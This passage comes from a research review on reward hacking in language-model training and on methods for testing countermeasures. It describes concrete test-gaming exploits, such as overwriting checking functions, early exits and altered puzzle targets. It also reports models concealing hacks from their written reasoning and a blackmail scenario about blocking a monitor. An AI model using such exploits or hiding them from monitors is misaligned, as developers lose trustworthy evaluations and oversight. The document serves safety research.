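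A further experiment on the larger Qwen3-32B shows a floor effect and a way around it. The team trained the model to imitate recorded attempts at command-line tasks, about half of which were hacks, and tested it on 99 new tasks. Under an ordinary prompt, almost every method gave a hack rate below about 5%, including the sham version of GRAFT. The team then told the models to look for solutions that subverted the task. The untrained model now hacked in about 30% of tasks and the sham version in about 80%, while the model trained with GRAFT never hacked. The ordinary prompt had made a useless version of the method look about as good as the real one. (Each result comes from a single training run, and a model that ignores an explicit request to hack is not necessarily what developers want.)

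The team also used SmolLM2-135M, a model with only 135 million parameters. In one task, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a bonus for adding words like "indeed" or "actually". The monitor detected "actually" but not "indeed". Without a countermeasure, the model used both words often. With penalties, it settled on "indeed". Even a model this weak can show how a countermeasure fails if the exploit is easy enough.

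*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* also reports hack rates without its countermeasure, which penalises a model for changing how it predicts the text of the prompt but leaves its answers unrestricted. With the countermeasure, hack rates stayed below 3% on three tasks where standard training produced rates of up to 100%. How impressive the result is on each task therefore depends on the hack rate that standard training produced on that task.

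### Whether such tests are too artificial

Harder tasks and easier exploits produce more hacking, but they can also make a test less like real training. *From Rebound to Remedy* acknowledges that developers do not normally let a model rewrite its own tests, and that removing this permission is generally simpler than using the paper's countermeasure. The setup was meant to make hacking easy to observe, not to imitate a production system.

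Other researchers defend their set-ups as realistic. *Steering RL Training* argues that its loophole resembles an ordinary programming mistake. If developers define the tests first and then run the model's code in the same place, the code can overwrite the tests. Thaman's unhardened environment follows common practice in public benchmarks, which often leave test files where an agent can read them, and Thaman added no further weaknesses. Harder tasks may also be more realistic, since people increasingly give agents long, difficult work. A model that never hacks on short exercises may still hack on a real project.

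The objection is right if these experiments are used to estimate how often a model will hack in ordinary use. That estimate requires realistic tasks, however rare the hacks turn out to be, and a hack rate of 79% on a deliberately flawed task can't provide it. But a test of whether a countermeasure can stop hacking still needs a model that hacks.

A more serious problem is that easy exploits are often easy to detect. A monitor can easily spot a rewritten test function, but may miss a program that is subtly wrong in ways the tests do not cover. A countermeasure that works on the blatant exploit may therefore fail on the subtle one. Ward and colleagues found this with penalties, which eliminated the exploit their monitor could detect but left the model using another. They acknowledge that they picked tasks and monitors for which penalties would fail, and they did not measure how often this happens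 in practice.

Researchers can also make honest work too difficult, and ImpossibleBench is the extreme case. *Steering RL Training* avoided wrong tests like those in ImpossibleBench because a model may be unsure whether the developers want it to follow the description or satisfy the tests. Tasks that are hard but possible avoid this confusion and also let researchers check whether a countermeasure harms honest performance.

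Testing at several levels of difficulty would help answer the objection. If a countermeasure prevents about the same share of hacking on moderately hard and very hard tasks, we can more reasonably expect a similar share on realistic ones. If the share changes with difficulty, a result from the hardest tasks alone would be misleading. Thaman's benchmark suits this kind of test because each task has two versions with nominally the same exploits, but Thaman reports the effect of hardening only as an average over all tasks.

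Harder tasks make hacking more rewarding compared with honest work, but they do not reveal the exploit, so they cannot help if the model has not already learned it.

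## Seeding exploits through prompts, documents and examples

When a model does not know an exploit, researchers can supply the knowledge themselves, a step known as seeding. There are three main ways to do it. For the early exit, they would look like this:

- A description in the prompt: every attempt begins with a text explaining that a program can end early and still pass.
- Synthetic document fine-tuning: before reinforcement learning, the researchers train the model on invented articles and blog posts about the early exit. The prompts used later do not mention it.
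- Hacking examples in the fine-tuning data: the researchers train the model to imitate complete attempts, some of which pass by ending the program early.

Descriptions and documents mainly help a model notice the flaw. Examples also give it working code and make it more inclined to hack. If a model still can't write a working exploit with all three, it is below the capability threshold, and seeding will not produce any hacking for a countermeasure to prevent.

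### Descriptions in the prompt

In March 2026, Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute tried both prompts and documents on four open models: Olmo 3 7B and 32B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20b and 120b. In the prompt experiments, they described the always-equal object, the early exit and the patched report, and asked the models not to use them. All four models learned to hack under most training settings, although the team had trouble getting the largest to hack consistently.

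The team tried everything from subtle hints to complete code, and the 32-billion-parameter model hacked most consistently when given detailed descriptions in plain English. Full code also has the drawback that a model may simply copy it from the prompt.

Describing an exploit to a model doesn't guarantee that the model will learn to use it. Jose and Stastny gave Llama 3.3 70B worked examples of the early exit and of hardcoding, then trained it for 24 steps on problems with wrong tests. In some runs, the model never learned to hack. Those runs were still useful, because misalignment rose only in the runs where the model learned to hack.

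Describing an exploit in the prompt is the easiest way to seed it, but developers would not normally list a test harness's flaws there. Seeding it through training documents is more realistic, since models already train on large amounts of internet text, which may well include discussions of reward hacking.

### Synthetic documents that explain the exploits

For the document experiments, Golechha and colleagues generated about 70,000 invented news articles, research papers and blog posts about the three exploits. They trained each model on these documents twice, briefly trained it to follow instructions, and then began reinforcement learning with no hints in the prompt. They were reproducing an Anthropic experiment without access to the company's models or training environments, and they modelled their documents on Anthropic's.

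Before reinforcement learning, the team checked whether the models trained on documents had learned about the exploits. When asked general questions about reward hacking, these models named the specific exploits in 25–30% of answers, compared with 0–7% for the original models. But they still very rarely hacked on coding problems without hints, and the original models never did.

During reinforcement learning, both Olmo models learned to hack from the documents alone, in two runs each, but neither GPT-OSS model did. The GPT-OSS models were probably capable of it, because both had learned to hack when the prompt described the exploits. Because of a configuration error, the team also ran the document-trained models with those descriptions in the prompt, and all four learned to hack. Yudelson and Ivanov got GPT-OSS 120b to hack without any seeding, in more varied environments.

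One possible reason for the difference is that OpenAI had already finished training the GPT-OSS models when they were given the documents, whereas the Olmo models had not yet been trained as assistants. That earlier training may have made the GPT-OSS models less likely to act on the documents' contents.

The documents alone were not enough even for the Olmo models, so the team also had to change the tasks and the training. It replaced its first set of coding problems with a much harder one and kept mainly problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely solved, which brought Sonnet's score down to about 5%. This made hacking more consistent, especially in the more capable models, as one would expect if hacking spreads when honest reward is scarce.

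The other change encouraged exploration in the models trained on documents. The team raised the limit on how much a single update can increase the probability of a piece of text, so that rare behaviour could spread faster. It also had the models make more attempts at each problem. A larger group of attempts is more likely to contain a hack, and it strengthens the effect of a lone success. A single hack has an advantage of about 2.6 under the GRPO formula when the other 7 attempts fail, and about 5.6 when the other 31 fail.

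### Documents that only discuss hacking

Documents that contain no examples of hacking can still affect a model's willingness to hack. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Hu, Wright and colleagues used two sets of invented documents. One set described Anthropic's model Claude as always hacking when it can, and the other described it as never hacking.

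The team tested the models on requests that tempted them to cheat. One asked for a persuasive phone review, where exaggerating the phone's features would count as a hack. In the largest model of one series, the hack rate rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the pro-hacking documents, or fell to 3.5% after the anti-hacking ones. In a version of Claude Haiku, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%. These rates may all be too high, because an innocent answer could meet some of the criteria for a hack, such as using pretentious language.

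Training on pro-hacking documents had far too small an effect on a more blatant exploit to be useful for testing countermeasures. The team gave the Haiku models simple Python problems and showed them the grading code, with comments pointing out that their answer could overwrite the test function. The original model tried this in 0.02% of cases and the one trained on pro-hacking documents in 0.09%. Only the second model succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

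The anti-hacking documents can also be seen as a countermeasure, in which case the results contain two floor effects. On the Python problems, the documents cut the rate of hacking attempts from 0.02% to 0.01%. By the earlier sample-size formula, reliably detecting a drop of that size would take about 235,000 samples per group. In the smallest model of the series, the documents did not reduce hacking on the tempting requests. Around 10–15% of that model's answers were irrelevant or off-task, and the team suspects that this hid any benefit.

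Further training can also remove the effect of seeding before anyone tests a countermeasure. When the team trained the Haiku models to be helpful and harmless assistants, attempts to overwrite tests returned to zero or close to it. But seeding may still have a hidden influence. In another experiment, models trained on pro-hacking documents seldom reasoned about reward after they were trained as assistants. Once reinforcement learning rewarded hacking, they reasoned about reward much more often than models that had not been trained on the documents.

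### A countermeasure test that needed seeding

*Countdown-Code*, from March 2026, gives the clearest example of a model on which countermeasures can be tested only after seeding. The model receives several numbers and must combine them all to reach a target. It edits two files, one containing the puzzle and a space for the answer, and the other containing the function that checks the answer. It can pass by solving the puzzle or by tampering with either file. A program can easily calculate the true reward by checking the answer against the original puzzle.

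One puzzle gives the numbers 6, 83, 96 and 10 and a target of 57. A solution is 83 − 10 − 96 ÷ 6. One trained model didn't find a solution, so it submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 and changed the target to 175. Another also failed and rewrote the checking function to return True for any answer.

The researchers first trained eight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to hack. The other six, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, got better at the puzzles.

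The seeding came from a common way of preparing models for reinforcement learning. The researchers had a stronger model, OpenAI's o4-mini, attempt the puzzles about 16,000 times and kept the 15,599 attempts that passed the tests. In about 1.2% of those, or roughly 187, o4-mini had failed to find a solution and cheated instead.

After fine-tuning on this data, the models still almost never hacked. But within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, they had begun to hack more often. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hack rates of 80–90% during training and more than 96% in the final evaluation. Neither had learned to hack under reinforcement learning alone.

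Suppose a team had tested several countermeasures on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without those 187 examples. All of them would have appeared to work perfectly, and so would doing nothing. On the seeded model, the differences are large:

| Countermeasure | Hack rate | Puzzles honestly solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 96% | under 4% |
| Mild prohibition in the prompt | below 20% | about 40% |
| Strict prohibition in the prompt | below 20% | falls to zero |
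| Inoculation prompting | below 20% | falls early, then partly recovers |
| Penalties for detected hacks | below 20% | recovers and keeps improving |
| Hacks removed from the examples | near zero | about 78% |

Under the strict prohibition, the model hardly hacked, but it also solved nothing. It had stopped passing the tests, much like the failing agent in Heath's MONA experiment, so measuring only hacking would make the prohibition look excellent. Penalties and cleaned data were better choices because they also preserved honest performance.

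### Why penalties need honest solutions

In *Countdown-Code*, an honest solution earns a reward of 1, a failure earns 0 and a hack earns 1 − p, where the researchers set the penalty p to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Even with the largest penalty, a hack earns 0.25 more than a failure.

If no attempt in a group solves the puzzle honestly, such a penalty has no effect. This experiment used groups of eight attempts. If one is a hack and the other seven are failures, all correctly formatted, the hack's advantage without a penalty is about 2.6. A penalty of 0.75 shrinks the hack's lead over the failures to a quarter of its size, but the standard deviation that GRPO divides by shrinks equally, so the advantage is still about 2.6.

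The penalty begins to work when the group also contains honest solutions. With two honest solutions, one hack and five failures, the average reward under the largest penalty is 2.25 ÷ 8, or about 0.28. The hack receives 0.25, so training now makes it less likely. With a penalty of 0.25, the hack receives 0.75, and the group would need six honest solutions for the average to exceed that. This fits the finding that larger penalties suppressed hacking more.

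The same penalty could therefore fail on a model that rarely solves the puzzles, even with a perfect detector. A seeded experiment shows that the penalty's effect depends on how well the model can solve the puzzles honestly.

### Models that still did not hack

Seeding did not work on every model in *Countdown-Code*. Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked at any point, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether some of the smaller models had seen too few hacks, the researchers seeded three models of about 3 billion parameters each with training sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks.

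| Model | Hack rate with 5% hacks | Hack rate with 10–20% hacks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | about 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | about 45–52% |

Hacking started earlier when the data contained a higher share of hacks, and in the two Qwen models it also became more common. The amount of data was constant, so the difference must come from the share of hacks.

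The results for Llama-3.2-3B suggest that this share matters more than the number of examples. The model stayed below 20% with the original data, which contained about 187 hacks, but reached about 80% with the smaller set, which contained 100 hacks among 2,000 examples. The comparison is not quite fair, because the original data also contained over 15,000 honest solutions, which may have made the model better at the puzzles and left it with less to gain from hacking.

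Honest examples may also explain Qwen2.5-3B's low hack rate. Its instruction-tuned version had reached about 60% with reinforcement learning alone, more than any seeded version. Seeding can thus reduce hacking if most examples demonstrate honest work. A researcher who assumed that seeding always raises the hack rate might credit a countermeasure with a reduction that came from the fine-tuning data.

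Something about the puzzles, the examples or the training, rather than a lack of ability, must have kept Llama-3.1-8B from hacking in *Countdown-Code*. Hu and colleagues at Meta trained a model of the same name on documents about the testing environment, and it learned to use the early exit, which is hardly easier than overwriting a checking function.

### Seeding can change the exploit

Examples may determine which exploit a model learns. In *Countdown-Code*, the seeded Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always overrode the checking function, as o4-mini had done in some of the examples. The unseeded Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct never overrode it, but changed the target in every hack and sometimes the numbers too.

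Making the checking function read-only would have blocked nearly all of the seeded model's hacks and none of the unseeded model's. The evidence that seeding caused this difference is incomplete, though, because the two models also differ in size. Another unseeded model, with 7 billion parameters, did not hack, so it had no exploits to compare.

With documents, the choice of exploit seems to depend more on the model. Hu and colleagues at Meta trained four models on documents about the same testing environment. Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B mostly used the early exit, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B used the patched report more than the early exit, and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B adopted the early exit later and less often.

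Seeded models may also reason unusually about their hacks. In the same experiment, Llama and Gemma left the exploit out of their written reasoning, or presented it as legitimate, in nearly 100% of hacks. The two Qwen models did so in about 30%. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning would therefore seem to work much better on Qwen than on Llama. It isn't clear how much of this comes from the documents, but the difference is a reason to test such a monitor on models that learned to hack in different ways.

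### Misalignment before any hacking

Seeding is a particular problem for tests of emergent misalignment, because training on the documents can make a model behave worse before it has learned to hack. Golechha and colleagues found a significant rise in misalignment after document training in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120b, but not in the two smaller models. They note that Anthropic had reported no such rise in the experiment they were reproducing.

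Jose and Stastny measured this effect separately from the effect of hacking. To test whether documents could prevent emergent misalignment, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. In one test, where the model could use blackmail to stop the company from introducing a monitoring system, its misalignment rate rose from about 0% to about 90% after this training and before any reinforcement learning.

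Leaving out that test, the average misalignment scores were as follows (higher is worse):

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.265 |
| Documents only | 0.298 |
| Documents, then reinforcement learning with the flaws repaired | 0.334 |
| Documents, then reinforcement learning with the flaws left open | 0.432 |

If the researchers had compared only the first and last rows, they might have attributed the whole increase of 0.167 to hacking. The run with the flaws repaired gives a better estimate, 0.098. The remaining 0.069 comes from the documents and from reinforcement learning in general, and a countermeasure that prevented all hacking would not remove it.

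When Jose and Stastny diluted the documents with ordinary text, reducing them from half of the training data to 10% or 1%, the initial misalignment rose slightly.

The content of the documents can also determine what a model later learns from hacking. Jose and Stastny invented documents claiming that AI systems that hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. A model given these documents used this kind of moral reasoning much more often after it learned to hack, while a model not given the documents showed no such change. For example, if seeding documents link reward hacking to deception, researchers may later measure deception that they taught the model to associate with hacking.

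Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that seeding might be necessary for emergent misalignment, since their unseeded models hacked often but showed almost no misalignment. The documents might teach a model to think of reward hacking as a single trait, typical of a malicious character. Yudelson and Ivanov also mention that models seeded only through prompts have become misaligned, which is evidence against this explanation. But a description in the prompt could have a similar effect to the documents, so this evidence does not settle the question.

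### Memorised tricks

A model may learn a seeded exploit as a fixed piece of code that it writes regardless of the problem. Golechha and colleagues consider this a limitation of their environments, where the same three exploits work on every task. They suspect that more varied exploits would force models to reason about each situation. A commenter on their post removed all written reasoning from 20 samples of one of the published models, and the model still hacked in every one.

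Seeding exploits can affect tests of countermeasures that act on a model's reasoning. A monitor may learn to recognise the seeded code and then miss an exploit that a stronger model finds on its own. It may also detect no suspicious reasoning, because a model that has been given the exploit can use it without reasoning about it.

In *Countdown-Code*, however, the seeded models' tendency to hack carried over to a different exploit. The researchers tested the models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, and showed them only some of the tests. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share of hacks rose from 3% in the original model to 38% in the seeded one for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. These hacks mostly hardcoded the visible answers, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had overridden the checking function on the puzzles.

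The researchers calculated hack rates as a share of passing solutions so that a model that failed every visible test would not seem to resist hacking. The rates may contain some errors because a language model judged which solutions were hacks, and it agreed only moderately to substantially with human reviewers.

### Prompts that are both seed and countermeasure

Seeding through the prompt can interfere with countermeasures that also work through the prompt. Golechha and colleagues' standard prompt already contained a prohibition. The hack rate under that prompt is a fair baseline for testing a monitor, but it understates how often the models would hack without any instructions. To test a prohibition, researchers need to compare hack rates with and without it while keeping the description of the exploits the same.

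The overlap is harder to avoid with inoculation prompting. In *Countdown-Code*, the inoculating text also described the exploit, explaining that the model could override the checking function to make the test pass. The model rarely hacked once the text was removed, but it may have come to associate hacking with that description rather than with permission to hack. A comparison run could include the description with an instruction not to use the exploit, then remove both at test time.

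Results on inoculation prompting also differ between seeded experiments. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B once with each of six prompt endings, and misalignment on two tests was highest with the endings that permitted or requested hacking. The method worked better for Jose and Stastny, but one of their two inoculation prompts became unreliable on the model seeded with documents, even though the prompt and the documents both presented hacking as acceptable. The way researchers seed a model can therefore affect whether this countermeasure appears to work.

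### Ways to check a seeded experiment

An unseeded comparison run shows how much the seeding contributed. It should match the seeded run, including any extra training, but leave out the information about exploits. The run with cleaned data in *Countdown-Code* does this well, since the model still learned from o4-mini's honest solutions. Its near-zero hack rate confirms that the 187 hacks caused the later hacking. A comparison with the original model could not have ruled out an effect of the fine-tuning itself.

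Hu and colleagues at Meta made two comparisons of this kind, one without the documents and one without reinforcement learning. In both cases, other models almost never copied hacks from the code these models wrote. So it took both the documents and reinforcement learning to produce models whose hacks spread to others.

Comparison runs can also help when seeding harms a model's other abilities. The Haiku models trained on Anthropic's documents wrote correct Python functions less often and had lower scores at the end of some later training. If researchers compare a seeded, treated model only with the original, they may blame the countermeasure for a loss of skill that the documents caused, so they also need a seeded model without the countermeasure.

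Researchers can hold out some exploits to test whether a countermeasure works beyond the seeded examples. For instance, they could seed the early exit and the patched report, and leave the always-equal object available without mentioning it. EleutherAI divided its 26 exploit types in a similar way, although fine-tuning mostly made its models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

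The penalties in *Countdown-Code* also reduced an exploit that the training had not penalised. As the researchers increased the penalty on the puzzles, hacking fell from 38% to 15% of passing solutions on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on a set of LeetCode problems. The relative reduction was about 61% on HumanEval, compared with at least 79% on the puzzles, so a test on the puzzles alone would have overestimated how well the penalties work on HumanEval.

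Finally, researchers should test a model after seeding and before reinforcement learning. They can check whether it knows the exploits, how often it uses them, how well it solves tasks honestly and whether it is already misaligned. Similar checks are useful whenever a model is trained on documents between two stages of an experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes models that learned to hack and were then trained on documents about an unrelated subject. When the researchers retested them, the models still edited test files, so the documents had not erased the hacking behaviour.

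But these checks can't predict how a model will behave after further training. The GPT-OSS models had learned about the exploits but did not learn to use them without hints, while the seeded Qwen models in *Countdown-Code* had hack rates near zero before reinforcement learning and over 96% after it. A model's statements about hacking don't reliably predict the effects of training either. The model trained by Jose and Stastny described reward hacking as acceptable, even when another model argued against it, yet became more misaligned after learning to hack than a model that had not been trained on the documents. The only reliable way to tell whether seeding has produced enough hacking for a test is to complete the reinforcement learning without the countermeasure.

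Seeding also requires researchers to know an exploit well enough to describe or demonstrate it. They can hold back some known exploits for testing, but they cannot seed one that nobody has thought of.

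## Searching for exploits that a model almost never uses

A model that never hacks in 1,000 attempts may still be likely to hack during a long training run, or hacks may be so rare that it almost certainly won't. Researchers have several ways to tell these cases apart without seeding exploits, but none is reliable when hacks are very rare.

### Asking the model to hack

The simplest check is to ask the model to find the exploit. Hu and colleagues at Meta used a suitable prompt in their training experiments, with wording from the earlier Anthropic experiment they were following. It includes the instruction "Please reward hack whenever you get the opportunity" and a reason, which is that the developers are testing their environments for weaknesses, so hacking counts as helpful. Without a reason like this, a model that is able to cheat but declines could be mistaken for one that is unable to.

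A model that hacks when asked can carry out the exploit, though it may rarely do so without being asked, as with Qwen 3 32B.

A model's failure to find an exploit when asked is weaker evidence than a success. One exploit in EleutherAI's testbed uses a standard Python tool to replace the checker's comparison function with one that always returns True. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B showed some ability to find this one only after fine-tuning on examples of other exploits. A team that had only asked the original models would have concluded that they couldn't find it.

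Researchers can also show a model some finished hacks and ask how they work, as Beigi and colleagues did throughout training. Among copies of the model that hacked in less than 5% of attempts, those that explained the hacks well were hacking in 37% of attempts twenty steps later, while those that explained them badly were still hacking in about 5%.

The same questions can reveal a model that has only stopped hacking for now. Beigi and colleagues took a model that hacked in about 40% of attempts and switched its training to the true reward. Its hack rate fell to 3%, but it could still explain hacks almost as well as before. When they restored the flawed reward, the model was hacking regularly within 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. This check covers only the three exploits the researchers already knew about.

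### Importance sampling

Plain sampling would need about a million attempts to find one hack at a rate of one in a million. Importance sampling makes hacks more frequent and then corrects for having done so. EleutherAI applied it to reasoning models, on the assumption that a model usually reasons about an exploit before using it. The method has four steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model, called the donor, on coding problems followed directly by exploits, with no reasoning in between.
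2. Let the donor reason about each problem before answering, and keep the reasoning from attempts that end in an exploit (about 34% of them).
3. Give the original model the same problem and the first few words of that reasoning, and let it continue.
4. Count the exploits, and weight each by how likely the original model was to write that opening itself.

For m attempts at one problem, the estimate is

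estimated hack rate = (1 ÷ m) × the sum of E × p ÷ q over all attempts

Here E is 1 if the attempt is a hack and 0 otherwise, p is the probability that the original model would write the opening, and q is the probability that the donor would. EleutherAI then averages the estimates over all problems with the same type of exploit.

Suppose the donor uses two openings, A and B, half the time each. The original model would write A once in 100,000 attempts and B once in a million. The weight p ÷ q is then 0.00002 for A and 0.000002 for B. The researchers start 50 attempts with each opening, and the model hacks in 10 of the attempts that start with A and 25 of those that start with B. The estimate is

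(10 × 0.00002 + 25 × 0.000002) ÷ 100 = 0.0000025

or one hack in 400,000 attempts, from a sample of only 100.

The openings have to lead to exploits and be ones the original model might plausibly write. A fine-tuned copy is a good source of such openings. Fine-tuning changed its answers but did not directly train its reasoning, so it still reasons much like the original.

EleutherAI compared the donor's openings with some written by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Early in training, the original model had about a 1 in 7 million chance of writing a typical five-word opening from the donor, and about a 1 in 3 trillion chance of writing one from Claude. The donor's openings led to exploits in 4.1% of attempts, compared with 0.5% for Claude's. Longer openings from the donor produced more exploits (18.6% at 100 words), but the original model was far less likely to write them, so each exploit counted for less.

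### Estimates and measured rates

To test the method, EleutherAI needed a model whose hack rate rose from almost nothing. It fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on 14 types of exploit and saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. It then measured hacking on 10 other types, with hints in the problem descriptions. It also ran the earlier checkpoints 64 times on each problem in the ordinary way to find their actual hack rate.

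| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000003 | 0.00029 |
| 6 | 0.00005 | 0.0030 |
| 15 | 0.00000005 | 0.0045 |
| 25 | 0.00031 | 0.011 |
| 44 | 0.012 | 0.066 |
| 76 | 1.4 | 0.35 |
| 228 | 1.1 | 0.61 |

At the first three checkpoints in the table, the estimates were two to five orders of magnitude too low. Between checkpoints 6 and 15, they fell a thousandfold while the measured rate rose. These early estimates were typically based on one to ten successful exploits. The measured rate at checkpoint 1 is also uncertain because it is based on two exploits in about 10,000 attempts, but that cannot explain a gap of five orders of magnitude.

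By checkpoint 44 the estimate was within a factor of six of the true hack rate, but the model was then hacking in 6.6% of attempts, so ordinary sampling would have found the hacks anyway. Later estimates exceeded 1, which is impossible for a hack rate.

Four types of exploit did not appear in ordinary attempts before checkpoint 25. They were generally more complicated than the ones that appeared earlier. In one, the program searches the variables of the code that called it for the expected answer and returns it. At each of the first three checkpoints, the model made about 4,000 attempts at problems with these four exploits and never hacked. By the last checkpoint, it hacked in 44% of attempts. A countermeasure tested only on the early checkpoints would have seemed to prevent all four.

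The trend in the estimates was more useful than their size. EleutherAI tried to use how fast the estimate rose at the start of training to predict which exploit types a model would eventually use in more than 10% of attempts. Six of the 16 cases passed 10%. The method ranked a case that passed above one that did not 90% of the time with the first two checkpoints, and every time with the first three. The rate was 82% with openings from a Qwen donor, and no better than guessing with openings from Claude.

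EleutherAI acknowledges that this was an easy task. Eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on data without exploits and only two from the model trained on exploits, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to hack from one that was not. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, and hacking may develop less predictably under reinforcement learning.

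### Hacks that begin with ordinary reasoning

EleutherAI traced the low estimates to the assumption that a model reasons about an exploit before using it. It searched the reasoning behind the measured exploits for words such as "cheat" and "bypass". At checkpoint 15, 35 of the 56 exploits contained no such word. In those cases, the model had reasoned normally and then written code that happened to exploit the flaw. At checkpoint 44, only about 17% of exploits lacked these words, and in the rest, the first one typically appeared 41% of the way through the reasoning. The donor's openings pointed towards an exploit from the start, so they missed how most early hacks arose.

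In the example with openings A and B, suppose the model also hacks in 1 of every 10,000 attempts that begin with ordinary reasoning. Nearly all its attempts begin that way, so its true hack rate is about 1 in 10,000, roughly 40 times the estimate. In theory, the method corrects for this if the donor sometimes writes ordinary openings too. But if the donor did so once in 1,000 attempts, the researchers would need about 10 million attempts to expect one hack that follows an ordinary opening. That hack would have a weight of about 1,000, so if it appeared in a sample of 100, it would raise the estimate to about 10. A few very large weights probably also explain the estimates above 1 in the table.

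High estimates therefore deserve more trust than low ones. The estimate is correct on average and never negative, so it can reach ten times the true rate at most 10% of the time, but there is no similar limit on how far it can fall below the true rate. If a model with no observed hacks gets a high estimate, that is a good reason to expect some soon. A low estimate doesn't establish that a training run is safe, because it may only mean that the donor's openings missed the model's usual route to a hack. It also gives no information about exploits missing from the donor's training examples.

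Importance sampling has worked better for estimating how often models give users harmful answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) shifted the internal activations of a copy of a model away from refusal. They had this copy start each answer and the original model finish it. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, even for probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

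One likely reason is that a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, whereas a hack can begin anywhere in a long chain of reasoning. But the team did not test models that reason before answering. Its main comparison also left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful answer, so it doesn't show how accurate the method is for the rarest behaviour.

Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a Microsoft model, had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. When they reworded the question without changing its meaning, the chance rose to 19%. If hacking is similarly sensitive to wording, a rate that is near zero on one set of prompts may be higher on another.

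### Forecasting from extreme values

Some problems tempt a model more than others, and the first hack will probably come from one of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used the riskiest prompts in a small sample to forecast the riskiest prompt in a much larger one. For each prompt, they estimate p, the probability that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour, and convert it into a score:

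score = −log(−log p)

They then take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes such as record floods, suggests that these points lie close to a straight line under fairly general conditions. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the sample.

Suppose a team tests 1,000 coding problems and finds that the hack probability is at least 10⁻⁶ on the riskiest 1% and at least 10⁻⁴ on the riskiest 0.1%. If the scores follow a straight line, the exponent shrinks by the same factor each time the problems become ten times rarer, here by a third, from 6 to 4. One problem in 10,000 should then have a hack probability of at least 10^−2.67, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 should reach 10^−1.78, or 1.7%. The team would therefore forecast a substantial hack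 probability on some problems, even though the highest in its sample was about 1 in 10,000.

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast how risky the worst prompt would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. In a smaller test with real answers, they had to sample answers to each prompt 100 to 500 times.

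To work for hacks during training, the method would need a hack probability for each problem rather than a yes or no. If fewer than ten problems have a measurable probability above zero, there is no line to fit, which is a floor effect in the forecast. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to measure small probabilities with less compute, and Angell and colleagues have since done this for harmful answers. But openings that miss most early hacks, as EleutherAI's did, would also make the forecast too low.

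The sample must also contain every kind of problem that matters. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) trained an agent to cross small grids, about 0.15% of which contained many traps. A sample of 96 grids usually included none of these, while a set of 1,920 included about three, so the forecast from the sample was too low. One badly flawed test harness among several hundred could cause the same error in a coding experiment. The forecast was also too low for all eleven language models that Schwarzer and Niekum tested on real toxic messages from users.

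The proposed remedy is to fine-tune the model until the forecast becomes accurate. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold in the grids, but it also changed how the agent behaved. It is therefore unsuitable for measuring an unmitigated hack rate, which has to come from the unmodified model.

Finally, the method assumes that the model stays the same as the number of prompts grows, but reinforcement learning changes the model at every step. A forecast could estimate how likely the current model is to hack somewhere in the next batch of problems, but researchers would have to measure the probabilities again once training had reinforced that hack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) has the same limitation. It estimates rare behaviour using only a model's answers, but for fixed models and for overlong or repetitive text rather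 than hacks.

### How soon a rare hack becomes common

Even an exact hack rate would not show how close a model is to hacking regularly. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes an experiment in which a one-billion-parameter model wrote stories about an ancient forest and earned a hidden reward for using a particular word. "Midnight" appeared in 1.6% of stories at the start and in half of them after 18 steps. "Copper" started at 0.31% and took 45 steps to reach half. "Tuesday" started at 0.16% and had reached 47.7% when training stopped at step 100.

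Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe. The experiment only partly supports this, because none of the words was very rare. With 128 stories per step, "Tuesday" would appear about once every five steps from the beginning. A word a thousand times rarer would appear about once every 5,000 steps, so the model would probably never have used it in a run of this length.

The starting hack rate is also a poor guide to how soon a model will learn to hack when the training differs. Across 325 training runs on coding problems, *SimHack* found that a model with a higher initial hack rate could take longer to reach the point where half its attempts were hacks. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of attempts per problem all changed the timing, and more attempts could make hacking emerge sooner.

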